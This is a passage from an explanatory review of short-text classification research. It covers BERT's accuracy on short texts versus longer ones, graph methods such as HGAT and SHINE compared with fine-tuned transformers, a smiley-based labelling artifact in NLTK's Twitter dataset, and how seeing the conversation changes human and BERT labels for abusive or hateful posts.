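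In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews, people labelled both whole sentences and the phrases inside them. *SentiBERT* (2020) reports that plain BERT, choosing between five labels from very negative to very positive, got 64.5 percent of the phrases right but only 50.7 percent of the whole sentences. Differences in the mix of labels could account for part of that gap, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that shorter texts are easier.

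*Latent Variable Sentiment Grammar* (2019) gives results for an older type of network on the same treebank, with both five labels and two. With five, it got 82.8 percent of phrases and 51.5 percent of sentences right. With only positive and negative, it got 86.9 percent of phrases and 89.4 percent of sentences, so the order is reversed. The likely reason is that many short phrases, and nearly all single words such as "the" or "film", are neutral and therefore easy to label. (The phrase scores in the two papers aren't comparable. *SentiBERT* lists a similar older network at 61.7 percent, so the papers probably counted different phrases.)

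In the second study of social-media posts, the misclassified posts were longer on average than the training posts. Belisario, Hale and Rocher (2025), in *Into the crossfire*, fine-tuned a Portuguese BERT model to find reports of shootings in Brazilian tweets. The model mislabeled 89 of 1,211 test posts, which averaged 104 characters, compared with 80 for the training posts. Human rights analysts who used the tool in their daily work also noticed that it sometimes misjudged long texts.

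This comparison is imprecise because it compares the errors with the training posts instead of the test posts that the model classified correctly. Of the 89 errors, 61 were reports of shootings that the model missed, so if such reports tend to be longer than other tweets, the errors would be longer too. Emoji may also account for some of the extra length if the researchers measured posts after replacing emoji with written descriptions, since 23 percent of the errors contained emoji, compared with 13 percent of the training posts.

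Studies of other texts and models give mixed results. *Pre-train, Interact, Fine-tune* (2019) grouped Yelp reviews by length and found the fewest errors in the group from 100 to 200 (presumably words). Shorter reviews had more errors, as the clue-counting argument predicts, but so did longer ones. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested two small LLMs on notes about violent events in Nigeria. The correlation between a note's length and the chance of an error was −0.055 for one model and 0.005 for the other, both practically zero. *Interpretation of Semantic Tweet Representations* (2017) found that longer tweets made it harder to work out the order of the words, but that length had no bearing on detecting slang.

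Hoang and Vu (2020), in *Not-NUTs at W-NUT 2020 Task 2*, built their competition system on the assumption that length matters. They trained 13 versions of BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, to recognise informative tweets about COVID-19. Combining the votes of all 13 gave an F1 score of 0.9130 for informative tweets. The team then picked the best seven versions separately for tweets of up to 22 words, 23 to 44 words and more than 44 words, and the score rose to 0.9182. That is about five fewer errors on 1,000 tweets, and part of the gain may come from dropping the weakest versions.

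### Short sentences, for BERT and for people

Edwards, Rogers and colleagues (*Predicting Themes within Complex Unstructured Texts*, 2020) fine-tuned BERT to sort sentences from official reports on serious incidents involving children or vulnerable adults into five themes, such as mental health issues or contact with agencies. They compared it with fastText at different sentence lengths. BERT did better than fastText on short sentences, and the two were within 1 percent of each other on long ones. Short sentences may still be harder for both models, but they don't seem to be a special weakness of BERT.

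Edwards and colleagues also gave the same task to two social scientists, who averaged an F1 score of 0.45 on 100 single sentences and 0.60 on 100 three-sentence passages. BERT scored 0.61 and 0.60, so the longer texts helped the people but not the classifier.

The labels may be the reason. The original annotators labelled whole passages, and each sentence received the label of its passage. A sentence that mentions depression could therefore be labelled with another theme, and someone who saw only that sentence would have little chance of choosing that label. BERT learned from 2,736 sentences labelled in this way. Its test sentences came from the same reports as its training data, whereas the passages came from new ones, which could hide a benefit of the longer texts.

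### Cutting texts short

Cutting the same texts to different lengths keeps the topic, the author and the label constant. Most experiments of this kind use news articles or scientific papers.

*Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (2024) cut Indonesian news articles to 70 tokens before classifying them. Keeping the first 70 gave an F1 score of 0.778, close to the score on the full text. Taking 30 tokens from the beginning, 20 from the middle and 20 from the end gave 0.771, so it hardly mattered which part of the article BERT received. In a thesis from before BERT, *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017), classifiers found a document's category more than 80 percent of the time from 50 words, and only about 86 percent of the time from 500.

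The loss can be much larger when only the title is left. *Using Titles vs. Full-text as Source for Automated Semantic Document Annotation* (2017) compared titles with full text on the same documents, again with a network from before BERT. With titles alone, the classifier kept 95 percent of its full-text F-score on Reuters news but only 58 percent on New York Times articles. How much accuracy a classifier loses on short text therefore depends on the collection and its labels.

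Short texts are easier to collect, so more training data can make up for the loss. In *Using Deep Learning for Title-Based Semantic Subject Indexing* (2018), titles did worse than full texts with the same number of training documents. With many more titles, the best title classifier beat the best full-text one by 9.4 percent on economics publications and came within 2.9 percent of it on medical ones. Edwards and colleagues found that BERT did better when trained on many single sentences than on fewer but longer passages, even when tested on passages.

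These results may not carry over to tweets. The tasks mostly involve identifying a topic, which an article mentions repeatedly, so much of the text lost in shortening it is repetition. A tweet usually contains less repetition. But its author meant it to be read at that length, whereas the first 50 words of an article may stop before the main point.

### Where short texts clearly are harder

Results from detectors of AI-written text fit the clue-counting argument much better. *AIDetx* (2024) took 3,000 texts of about 1,500 characters and tested its detector on only the first 50 characters, then the first 100, and so on. Accuracy rose until it levelled off at about 400 characters on one dataset and 600 on another, both far longer than most tweets. The texts were the same at every length, so differences in topic or label can't explain the rise.

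Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, analysed the errors of a detector that uses 30 measurable features of a text, such as vocabulary variety. Human texts wrongly flagged as AI-written averaged 221 words, against 421 for those correctly identified. AI texts that the detector missed averaged 177 words, against 243 for those it caught. The most common length was 34 words among the false alarms and 14 among the missed AI texts. A few very long texts inflate the averages, and the medians are closer together, at 171 against 212 words for human texts and 183 against 198 for AI texts.

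Identifying who wrote a text is a similar task. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) found that reviews with a median length of 50 to 60 characters contained too few signs of who wrote them. Adding more posts brought diminishing returns, as in the table of clues.

The difference is probably because signs of authorship are weak and spread over the whole text, whereas one word can make an opinion or a topic clear. Some signs of authorship, such as how often a writer repeats words, barely exist in a single sentence. If this is right, length should matter more for labels that depend on style than for those that depend on content, and several common tweet tasks, such as irony detection, may fall in between.

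### What a clean test would need

A clean test would use versions of the same post that differ only in length. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019) shows how to produce them. The researchers paid people to shorten 60 tweets in fixed steps, then asked others three comprehension questions about each short version. If someone answered a question wrongly, another worker shortened the tweet again. The essential information usually survived until about a fifth of the original length was left. The study measured which versions readers preferred and didn't involve a classifier, but the same method would work for one.

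People who see only the shortened version would then have to label it again. If they can no longer tell what the original label was, the post has lost necessary information, and no classifier could be expected to do better. If they can still tell but BERT can't, the short length is a problem for BERT itself. The people shortening the posts would also have to keep the slang, typos and emoji, or the short versions would be cleaner than the long ones.

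The classifier would need the same number of training examples at every length, and some of its training posts should be as short as the test posts. Otherwise it might fail on short posts only because its training data contained few of them. The test would also need many posts. With 1,000 different posts at each length and an accuracy of about 80 percent, chance can produce a gap of 3.5 points between two lengths. Using the same posts at every length would reduce this noise. None of the studies above ran such a test on tweets with a BERT-type classifier.

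## Methods built for short texts, and how they compare with plain BERT

Many researchers have assumed that short texts are hard to classify and have designed specialised classifiers for them. The assumption comes from classifiers that predate BERT, which judge a new text mostly by the words it shares with the labelled examples. Two long articles about graphics cards share dozens of words, but two short posts on the subject, such as "My new GPU died after two days" and "Nvidia prices are insane", may share none. A classifier that only counts words then can't use one post to label the other. The usual remedy is to add outside information, such as the fact that Nvidia makes GPUs.

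Even people sometimes need such information. *Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Short Text Classification* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Birthday girl is an amusing ride", which is puzzling unless you know that *Birthday Girl* is a film.

BERT-type classifiers have outside information too, because they are pretrained on billions of words of other text. A specialised method is therefore worth the extra effort only if it adds something that pretraining doesn't.

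### Topics and concepts

An early method by Phan, Nguyen and Horiguchi (2008) finds the topics of short texts with the help of an outside collection of text, according to *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Semi-supervised Short Text Classification* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2019). A topic model learns topics from the collection by finding words that tend to occur together. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, so a hardware topic might give high probabilities to "GPU", "Nvidia" and "driver". The model then estimates how much of each topic a short text contains, and an ordinary classifier receives these shares along with the words. If the model estimates that a post containing "GPU" is 80 percent hardware and one containing "Nvidia" is 70 percent, the classifier can treat them as similar.

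The weakness of using topics is that the model has to estimate them from the same few words. Topics are also little help in identifying opinions, since "love my GPU" and "hate my GPU" have the same topic.

Other methods look words up in a knowledge base, a database of things and the categories they belong to. SECNN, which Karl and Scherp included in their comparison, uses one called Probase. SECNN first matches misspelled words to similar entries in its table of word vectors, then uses attention to find related words and adds the categories from Probase. Finally, a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, chooses the label. Many words belong to several categories ("Apple" is a company and a fruit), so such methods still need the rest of the post to choose between them.

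### Linking posts in a graph

Since 2019, many specialised methods have used graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In Hu and colleagues' HGAT, the nodes are all the texts in a dataset, the topics found in them and the entities they mention (things with their own Wikipedia articles). HGAT links each text to its two most likely topics and to the entities it mentions. It also links two entities if their vectors are similar enough.

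Suppose we want to sort three posts into technology and sport, and we know the labels of two of them. To keep the graph small, each post gets only one topic:

| Post | Known label | Topic | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "My new GPU died after two days" | Technology | Hardware | GPU |
| B: "Nvidia prices are insane" | None | Hardware | Nvidia |
| C: "What a goal by Messi" | Sport | Football | Messi |

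The graph has eight nodes (three posts, two topics and three entities). Six of its links come from the table, and a seventh connects GPU with Nvidia.

A graph neural network works in rounds, called layers, in which every node mixes its neighbours' information into its own. In a simplified version, each node holds one number, positive for technology and negative for sport. Post A starts at 1, post C at −1 and every other node at 0. In each round, every node replaces its number with the average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers.

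After one round, the hardware topic's value is 0.33, the average of its own 0, A's 1 and B's 0. Post B is still at 0 because all its neighbours started at 0. In the second round, B's value becomes 0.11, the average of its own 0, the hardware topic's 0.33 and the Nvidia entity's 0. Because this value is positive, the network labels B as technology, although B shares no word with A. Post C has no influence on B because no path connects them.

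The path through the entities is longer. It takes three rounds, because information from A has to pass through GPU and Nvidia before it reaches B. *HGAT* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a longer paper on the same method, uses only two rounds.

The real HGAT passes on vectors instead of single numbers. It learns to combine them in ways that reduce its errors on the labelled posts. It also learns attention weights, which are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant neighbours. In Yang and colleagues' tests, these weights added 0.6 to 2.3 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset.

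SHINE, a method by Wang and colleagues, links posts directly, which they point out HGAT never does. It starts with three graphs, one of words, one of parts of speech such as noun and verb, and one of entities from a knowledge base. In the word graph, it links two words if they occur close together more often than chance would predict. SHINE then uses the three graphs to build a vector for each post, and links posts whose vectors are similar. Each vector has three parts, all scaled to the same length, so the similarity of two posts is the sum of three scores, each at most 1. SHINE links the posts if the total is at least 2.5. Scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 add up to 2.65, so those posts would be linked. If the word score were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the total would be 2.45 and they wouldn't be. SHINE recalculates the links throughout training as the vectors change.

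Wang and colleagues also removed one part of SHINE at a time. On tweets, the full method got 72.5 percent right. It got 68.5 percent without the entity graph, which brings in the knowledge base, and 60.9 percent without the word graph, which tracks the words that occur together in the tweets. SHINE's accuracy on tweets therefore depends more on the dataset's own statistics than on the knowledge base. The knowledge base mattered more for the titles of medical papers, where accuracy fell from 45.6 to 30.2 percent without it.

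SimpleSTC is similar to SHINE but builds its word graph from Wikipedia articles. This gives it more examples of how words are used, which should help with words that are rare in the dataset.

### Methods that need the test posts in advance

In the example above, post B was already in the graph when training began. HGAT and SHINE are normally trained this way, with all the test posts in the graph but without their labels. Researchers call such methods transductive, and they call methods inductive if they can label posts they have never processed, as BERT can after fine-tuning.

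A website that checks new posts for abuse would have to rebuild the graph and retrain a transductive classifier whenever new posts came in. A transductive method can also learn from the wording of the test posts, which affects comparisons with other methods.

HGAT can be made inductive with a modest loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a version on the labelled texts plus 1,000 unlabelled ones, and linked new texts to this graph only when they arrived. Accuracy on tweets fell from 63.2 to 62.6 percent. The largest drop across their six datasets was 3.5 points, on news titles. But when they linked the new tweets only to one another, accuracy was 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing between two labels.

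### Transformers against specialised methods on six benchmarks

Until Karl and Scherp's 2022 comparison, papers on specialised methods rarely compared them with well-tuned transformers. Karl and Scherp fine-tuned BERT and five related models on six datasets. They ran some of the competing methods themselves and took other scores from the original papers. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of test texts labelled correctly. ESGNN is a graph network designed for short texts, and WideMLP ignores word order.

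| Dataset | BERT | Best transformer | ESGNN | WideMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories (R8) | 98.17 | 98.45 | 98.23 | 96.98 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.94 | 90.21 | 80.93 | 76.48 |
| Search snippets | 88.20 | 89.69 | 90.80 | 67.28 |
| Tweets ("Twitter") | 99.96 | 99.97 | no result | 99.86 |
| Questions (TREC) | 99.40 | 99.40 | no result | 97.00 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.37 | 94.78 | no result | 82.26 |

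Among the inductive methods, a transformer scores highest on every dataset except search snippets. One transductive method scored 98.53% on the 2,189 news stories in the test set, about two more correct answers than the best transformer.

ESGNN leads by 1.1 points on the search snippets, but its developers split the texts into training and test sets differently and cleaned them more thoroughly. Their Bi-LSTM, the same kind of older network as TweetEval's BLSTM, classified 84.81 percent of the snippets correctly. Karl and Scherp's Bi-LSTM, with the same settings but the standard version of the data, got only 68.15 percent right. That gap is fifteen times ESGNN's lead, so ESGNN probably wouldn't beat the transformers on the same data. Karl and Scherp attribute the gap to the cleaning, but they didn't test the two changes separately, and the different test set may also have been easier.

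The graph methods can also be slow to train. DADGNN, another graph network for short texts, took about 30 hours on the 140,238 training texts of STOPS, a dataset of product descriptions and business names. Fine-tuning BERT took 30 minutes on the same hardware, not counting its pretraining, which took a great deal of compute but doesn't have to be repeated for each task.

Karl and Scherp suggest that transformers do well because their weights already contain the kind of context that specialised methods add from outside. This is plausible, though their experiments don't test it directly. Word order may also matter. Many graph methods ignore it, and "good, not boring" contains the same words as "boring, not good". This would explain why the gap is larger on film reviews than on news stories, where a few words usually identify the subject. But word order can't be the whole explanation, because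 Karl and Scherp's Bi-LSTM takes it into account and starts from pretrained word vectors. It still got only 75.32 percent of the MR film reviews right, nearly 12 points less than BERT.

### Poorly tuned versions of BERT

Some papers report that a graph method beats BERT, but in several cases the BERT they tested was unusually weak. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, found that published scores for BERT on the MR film reviews range from 76.13 to 85.88 percent. Their own best run reached 86.86 percent. All of these scores are for the same standard version of BERT.

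The lowest BERT score comes from the paper that introduced GLTC, a graph method. GLTC scored 80.29 percent and seemed to beat BERT by about four points, but a well-tuned BERT would have beaten GLTC by more than six. Scherp and colleagues suspect that BERT's learning rate was too high, but the paper doesn't report it. The scores they list for learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5, the usual range for BERT, differ by only about one point. The GLTC paper also used special preprocessing, which may have removed clues that BERT could have used.

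Graph methods that contain a transformer do better, but the graph itself seems to add little. RoBERTa, fine-tuned by Scherp and colleagues, scored 88.68 percent on the same reviews, and a graph method built on RoBERTa scored 89.43 percent. C-BERT, which combines ESGNN with BERT, scored 86.06 percent, slightly below the 86.61 percent that Scherp and colleagues got with plain BERT.

### Twenty labelled examples per label

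Karl and Scherp's comparison also lists HGAT at 63.21 percent and SHINE at 72.54 percent on the Twitter dataset, far below BERT's 99.96 percent. These scores are not comparable, because HGAT and SHINE trained on 20 labelled tweets per label (40 in total), while BERT trained on 7,000. SimpleSTC's scores also come from 20 examples per label. Karl and Scherp note these differences in footnotes, but they are easy to miss when the scores are in the same table.

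The researchers behind HGAT and SHINE chose this setting on purpose. They argue that labelled posts are scarce in practice, since people have to label them by hand and some tasks need experts, while unlabelled posts are plentiful. A graph lets a classifier use both. When BERT has to learn from the same small number of examples, the graph methods come out ahead:

| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | BERT | HGAT | SHINE |
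|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2 | 40 | 52.00 | 63.21 | 72.54 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 2 | 40 | 53.48 | 62.75 | 64.58 |
| News titles | 7 | 140 | 58.17 | 61.72 | 62.50 |
| Search snippets | 8 | 160 | 81.53 | 82.36 | 82.39 |
| Medical titles | 23 | 460 | 21.76 | 42.68 | 45.57 |

The advantage is large on tweets, film reviews and medical titles, but less than one point on search snippets. *HeteGCN* (2020) similarly reports that a graph method not specific to short texts beat the best earlier models on several datasets when there were few labelled examples.

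However, BERT's scores in this table may be too low. Wang and colleagues took some of their scores from earlier papers, and their BERT figures match Yang and colleagues' to the last decimal, so both probably come from one experiment. On the tweets, BERT's accuracy was 52.00 percent but its macro-F1 was 43.34. The two labels are equally common, so this gap suggests that BERT gave most tweets the same label, which can happen when fine-tuning fails. When Yang and colleagues added a small convolutional network on top of BERT, accuracy on the tweets rose to 58.98 percent. Better settings might have raised it further, but BERT would still have needed a large gain to match SHINE.

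Wang and colleagues also say that SHINE tends to help more when texts are shorter. Its relative lead over the next-best method was largest on the tweets, at 12.8 percent, but it was only 1.3 percent on the news titles, which are the next shortest, and 2.9 percent on the longer film reviews. This is weak evidence for an effect of length, because there are only five datasets and they also differ in subject and number of labels.

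Having 20 examples per label is realistic for a new labelling project, but most standard tweet datasets are larger. Even TweetEval's smallest training set, the 355 tweets about climate change, averages over 100 tweets per label. None of these studies shows how many examples BERT needs to overtake the graph methods.

### The smileys in the "Twitter" dataset

BERT's 99.96 percent accuracy on the Twitter dataset means it mislabelled about one of the 3,000 test tweets. This is hard to reconcile with TweetEval's sentiment task, where RoBERTa-base mislabels more than a quarter of the tweets. TweetEval has a third label, neutral, which makes the task harder, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. WideMLP mislabelled only about four of the 3,000 tweets but nearly a quarter of the MR film reviews, though both datasets have two labels.

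The dataset consists of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative tweets that come with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. According to *Practice Session*, a programming tutorial from Python for Engineers, the tweets were labelled by their smileys, so a tweet with ":)" counted as positive. A classifier therefore only needs to find the smiley to match the label.

The tutorial tests this with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from individual words. After training on 8,000 tweets, it labelled 97 percent of the other 2,000 correctly. Removing all colons and round brackets, which breaks up the smileys, lowered accuracy to 75 percent and raised the number of errors from about 60 to about 500.

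The claim about how the tweets got their labels rests on the tutorial alone. NLTK's *Twitter HOWTO* describes them only as divided by sentiment into negative and positive. NLTK's sentiment analysis code includes lists of happy and sad emoticons, which fits the tutorial's explanation but doesn't show that anyone used them to label this dataset.

The other evidence supports it, though. All five negative tweets that the tutorial prints contain ":(". In one, the writer calls everything in IKEA's children's section cute and regrets being nearly 19. Without the smiley, many readers would probably not call that tweet negative. WideMLP's near-perfect score also fits, because a model that ignores word order can easily learn that one symbol decides the label. That BERT relied on the smileys too is an inference, since Karl and Scherp didn't test it without them.

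Smileys are a normal part of tweets, and a good classifier should use them. But if people assigned the labels by looking for smileys, a classifier can get the labels from the smileys alone, and a high score is almost no evidence of how well it understands the rest of the tweet.

The missing smileys may also explain part of the gap between BERT's 99.96 percent and SHINE's 72.54 percent. For HGAT and SHINE, the researchers removed very common words and words that occur fewer than five times in the dataset. For HGAT, they also removed "non-English characters", which probably included the smileys. This left an average of 3.5 words per tweet, compared with 11.64 tokens in Karl and Scherp's version. The graph methods were probably predicting sentiment from only a few words, which is much harder.

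Yang and colleagues gave BERT the tweets without this preprocessing, so its input should have included the smileys, but it still scored only 52 percent. Perhaps 40 examples were too few for BERT to learn that the smiley decides the label, or fine-tuning failed for some other reason. Their copy of the tweets may also have already lost its smileys.

Without the Twitter dataset, Karl and Scherp's benchmarks contain no social-media posts, so the transformers' convincing lead on the other five datasets is only indirect evidence about tweets.

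### Later comparisons

Scherp and colleagues, whose updated review covers methods published up to May 2026, conclude that graph methods don't improve on fine-tuned transformers on most datasets. They argue, among other things, that a graph built only from a collection of texts can't contain information that isn't already in the texts.

This argument is sound, but a graph may still make the information easier to learn from a few labelled examples. HGAT and SimpleSTC also draw on Wikipedia, which does add information. The review leaves SHINE out of its numerical comparison because SHINE used fewer training examples than is standard. The review's conclusion therefore applies mainly to tasks with plenty of labelled data, and it remains unclear whether graph methods are worth using with 20 examples per label.

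LLMs are now the main competitors in that setting. In the review, QLFR, which fine-tunes the LLM Llama 2 on 20 examples per label, scores 81.70 percent on the MR film reviews, compared with 64.58 percent for SHINE with the same number of examples. Part of the difference could come from the test data, since Scherp and colleagues warn that LLMs' pretraining data may include benchmark texts.

The review also reports results on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. BERT's F1 score, calculated for each comment and then averaged, was 54.2. The best transformer, DeBERTa, scored 56.5, and the better of two versions of WideMLP scored 40.1. The gap between BERT and WideMLP, which ignores word order, is much larger here than on the NLTK tweets. The review has no results for graph methods on this dataset.

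Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, tested twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. One of these is also called Twitter, but it is a different collection, with 6,997 tweets on six topics. On these tweets, a simple SVM based on word counts reached a macro-F1 of 64.0, and BERT reached 64.5. RoBERTa reached 78.4, about 14 points above BERT. The best of five fine-tuned LLMs reached 80.0, which was not significantly different from RoBERTa. Cunha and colleagues didn't include any specialised short-text classifiers.

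## Posts that cannot be understood without the conversation

Specialised short-text classifiers add general knowledge to a post, such as the fact that Nvidia makes GPUs. They don't add the message that the post answers, although the label of some replies depends on that message. The label can also depend on the author's other posts or on a share price, as with the StockTwits post "200 tomorrow".

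Nearly all experiments on missing context concern the messages before a post, and most of them are about abusive language.

### The best possible score from the text alone

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, give an example from Reddit. A man of average height writes that he doesn't care how tall other people are, and that they should pay for a better seat if they need more space. Someone replies "Found the short guy!" People who saw only the reply called it neutral, but those who also saw the first comment called it hateful because it disparages short men.

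Suppose the same four-word reply appears in ten threads, and it is harmless in six and hateful in four. A classifier that receives only the reply has the same input every time, so it gives the same answer every time. Its accuracy is highest if that answer is "harmless", which is right in six of the ten cases. Guessing "hateful" at random 40 percent of the time would lower its expected accuracy to 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

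The same reasoning gives a ceiling for a whole dataset. For each text, take the probability of its likeliest label, then average over all posts:

ceiling = Σ P(x) · max P(c | x)

Here x is a text, P(x) is the share of posts with that text, and P(c | x) is the probability that label c is correct for it. If 5 percent of posts are like "Found the short guy!" and the text alone determines the label of all the others, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 98 percent. If 40 percent are like this, the ceiling is 84 percent.

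A classifier that sees only the text of a reply gives identical replies the same label, even when their correct labels differ. This limits its accuracy, as it does for people who see only the text, and more training data or a larger model can't raise the limit. Adding the parent comment (the message that the post answers) can raise it, because identical replies to different comments then become different inputs.

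In the ten threads, always answering "harmless" gives the highest possible accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it misses all four hateful replies.

Researchers can't calculate the highest accuracy a classifier could reach on real posts from the text alone, because most texts occur only once and nobody knows how often they would be hateful in other threads. Instead, they have people label the same posts with and without the conversation and count how many labels change.

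### How often the conversation changes people's labels

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, started with 99,800 tweets that other researchers had labelled for abuse. About half were still online, and only 8,018 of these, or one in six, had an earlier tweet in the thread. Most tweets in the collection therefore had no earlier conversation to take into account.

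Three crowd workers read each of the 8,018 tweets together with the earlier tweets in its thread and decided whether it was abusive. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets without the thread. Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18 percent) abusive without the thread and 800 (10 percent) with it.

Many of the tweets that were relabelled as harmless contain swear words. In one thread, a user plans to phone somebody and ask, with plenty of swearing, why an email went unanswered. Another user replies "I'm fucking hanging up now". The reply sounds aggressive on its own, but it is a joke about the planned call.

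Menini and colleagues used the phi coefficient to measure how closely swearing and the abusive label go together. The coefficient is 1 if every tweet with a swear word is labelled abusive and no other tweet is, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It fell from 0.77 when tweets were labelled without the thread to 0.39 with it.

In the same study, people labeled tweets in longer threads abusive less often. When they could see the thread, they labeled 12 percent of tweets abusive if there was one earlier tweet and 6 percent if there were six or more. Part of this difference does not come from seeing the thread, because when people saw the tweets alone, they still labeled fewer of those from long threads abusive (14 percent against 20). But showing the thread removed a larger share of the abusive labels in long threads, 56 percent against 42 percent in short ones.

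A label can change even when the reader didn't need the thread. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reviews all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. One of the three researchers judged that 55 percent needed the thread, 31 percent had a mistake in one of the two labels, and 14 percent were unclear even with the thread. By this count, about 7 percent of the 8,018 tweets depended on the conversation.

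Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect in 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments. Crowd workers labeled comments as hate, counter-hate (comments that challenge hate or call it out) or neutral. One group saw the parent comment and another did not, and 38.3 percent of the labels differed. Yu and colleagues write in the abstract that judgments change for "most comments", which this figure does not support.

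Counter-hate was the hardest label to recognise without the parent comment. Of the comments that people labelled counter-hate when they saw the parent, they gave only 26 percent the same label without it, and called 55 percent neutral and 19 percent hateful. (Yu and colleagues describe these percentages the other way round in their text, but the headings of their table support this reading.) For example, one user insults women in general, and another replies by asking, with a swear word, whether the first user might be the problem. Alone, the reply looks like a plain insult.

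Two studies of other websites found much smaller effects. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of workers saw each comment with its parent comment and the discussion title, and the other saw only the comment. The labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent, but with such a small sample the true share could be between about 3 and 9 percent. Unlike on Twitter, context more often made comments look toxic, changing nine labels from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless.

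*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. Context changed the label for 5.3 percent of them, and this time it more often made a comment look harmless. The paper's example is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile unless you know that the parent comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

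### Why the studies found such different effects

The share of labels that change when people see the conversation ranges from 5 to 38 percent across datasets, largely because some datasets contain more obviously harmless posts than others. People label these posts harmless with or without the conversation, so including more of them lowers the share.

On Wikipedia, the workers without context called 11 comments toxic and those with context called 16, but they agreed on only 7. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, 13 were therefore labeled differently by the two groups. The table gives the same calculation for the other studies where the published numbers allow it. For Yu and colleagues, the calculation uses comments that at least one group called hate or counter-hate.

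| Study | Posts | How the researchers chose them | Labels that changed, all posts | Labels that changed, posts flagged by at least one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | At random | 5.2% | 65% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | At random | 5.3% | unknown |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All that had an earlier tweet in the thread | 13.3% | 64% |
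| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments | A hate word in the comment or its parent | 38.3% | 64% |

The three studies have almost identical results for flagged posts. They appear to conflict mostly because both groups considered 92 percent of the Wikipedia comments harmless, but only 79 percent of the tweets and about 40 percent of the Reddit comments. The close match among flagged posts is partly luck, especially since only 20 flagged comments came from Wikipedia.

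The last column also overstates the effect of missing context. Two groups of people will label some posts differently even if they see the same thing, and none of the studies had a second group label the posts under the same conditions. The judgments by Anuchitanukul and colleagues suggest that roughly half of the label changes are due to the conversation.

Some datasets have more flagged posts than others because they differ in platform, in how posts were chosen and in labels. Wikipedia editors are discussing an encyclopedia and are mostly polite. Yu and colleagues searched for hate words to find enough hateful comments, so their sample contains many doubtful cases. They also used a counter-hate label, which only makes sense for comments that respond to hate.

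The platform probably also explains the direction of the changes. Friends on Twitter often swear without malice, and the thread usually makes that clear. On Wikipedia, an insult can be worded politely. One comment in the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues reads "Great argument!", which could be praise or ridicule depending on the comment before it.

Sarcasm and irony also often depend on earlier messages. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* (2018) notes that even people often have trouble recognising sarcasm in a single message. In an older experiment by Wallace and colleagues, described in *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019), three students labelled about 3,000 Reddit comments for irony and could ask to see the thread. A classifier that had only the text tended to fail on the comments where the students had asked for the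 thread. The organisers of a 2020 competition on sarcasm detection supplied the whole preceding conversation with each reply from Twitter or Reddit.

### What BERT's score on isolated tweets means

Menini and colleagues also trained BERT on both versions of their labels. For the labels people chose without seeing the thread, BERT received only the tweet. For the labels people chose after seeing the thread, it received the earlier tweets as its first text and the tweet as its second.

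| | Labels chosen without the thread | Labels chosen with the thread |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's input | The tweet | The tweet and one earlier tweet |
| Macro-F1 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| F1 for "abusive" | 0.826 | 0.572 |
| Abusive tweets found | 87% | 52% |

Giving BERT the whole thread instead of one earlier tweet made no real difference (0.756). The lower scores could have been due to having fewer abusive examples, so Menini and colleagues retrained BERT on smaller versions of the two datasets, with 800 abusive tweets in each. The gap remained, at 0.903 against 0.772.

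The second task is harder because the tweet's words are less useful for predicting the label. A classifier that isn't given the thread can get most labels right by looking for swear words, but once the thread is included, it has to work out whether the swearing is aimed at somebody, which depends on how two messages relate. In the smaller dataset, BERT had only 633 abusive training examples to learn this from.

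The comparison also shows that the high score on the first task is misleading. The people who labelled isolated tweets lacked the same context as BERT, so they misread the same jokes. If they labelled the reply about hanging up abusive, BERT was marked correct for doing the same. The macro-F1 of 0.893 therefore shows that BERT is good at predicting how people react to an isolated tweet, which is easier than detecting abuse in a conversation.

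In the published counts, people labeled 1,472 tweets abusive without seeing the thread, but only about 600 of those kept the label when the thread was visible. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels given without the thread would have a macro-F1 of about 0.73 on the labels given with it. BERT's 0.766 is slightly better, so the result is less of a failure than the drop from 0.893 suggests.

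However, Menini and colleagues did not test BERT on the second set of labels without the thread, so the drop between the two sets of labels does not show whether the thread made BERT more or less accurate.

### Whether classifiers improve when they receive the parent comment

Answering that question requires keeping the labels the same and changing only the classifier's input. The labels should also come from people who saw the conversation. If those people saw only the post, the conversation had no influence on their labels, and a classifier has little to gain from seeing it.

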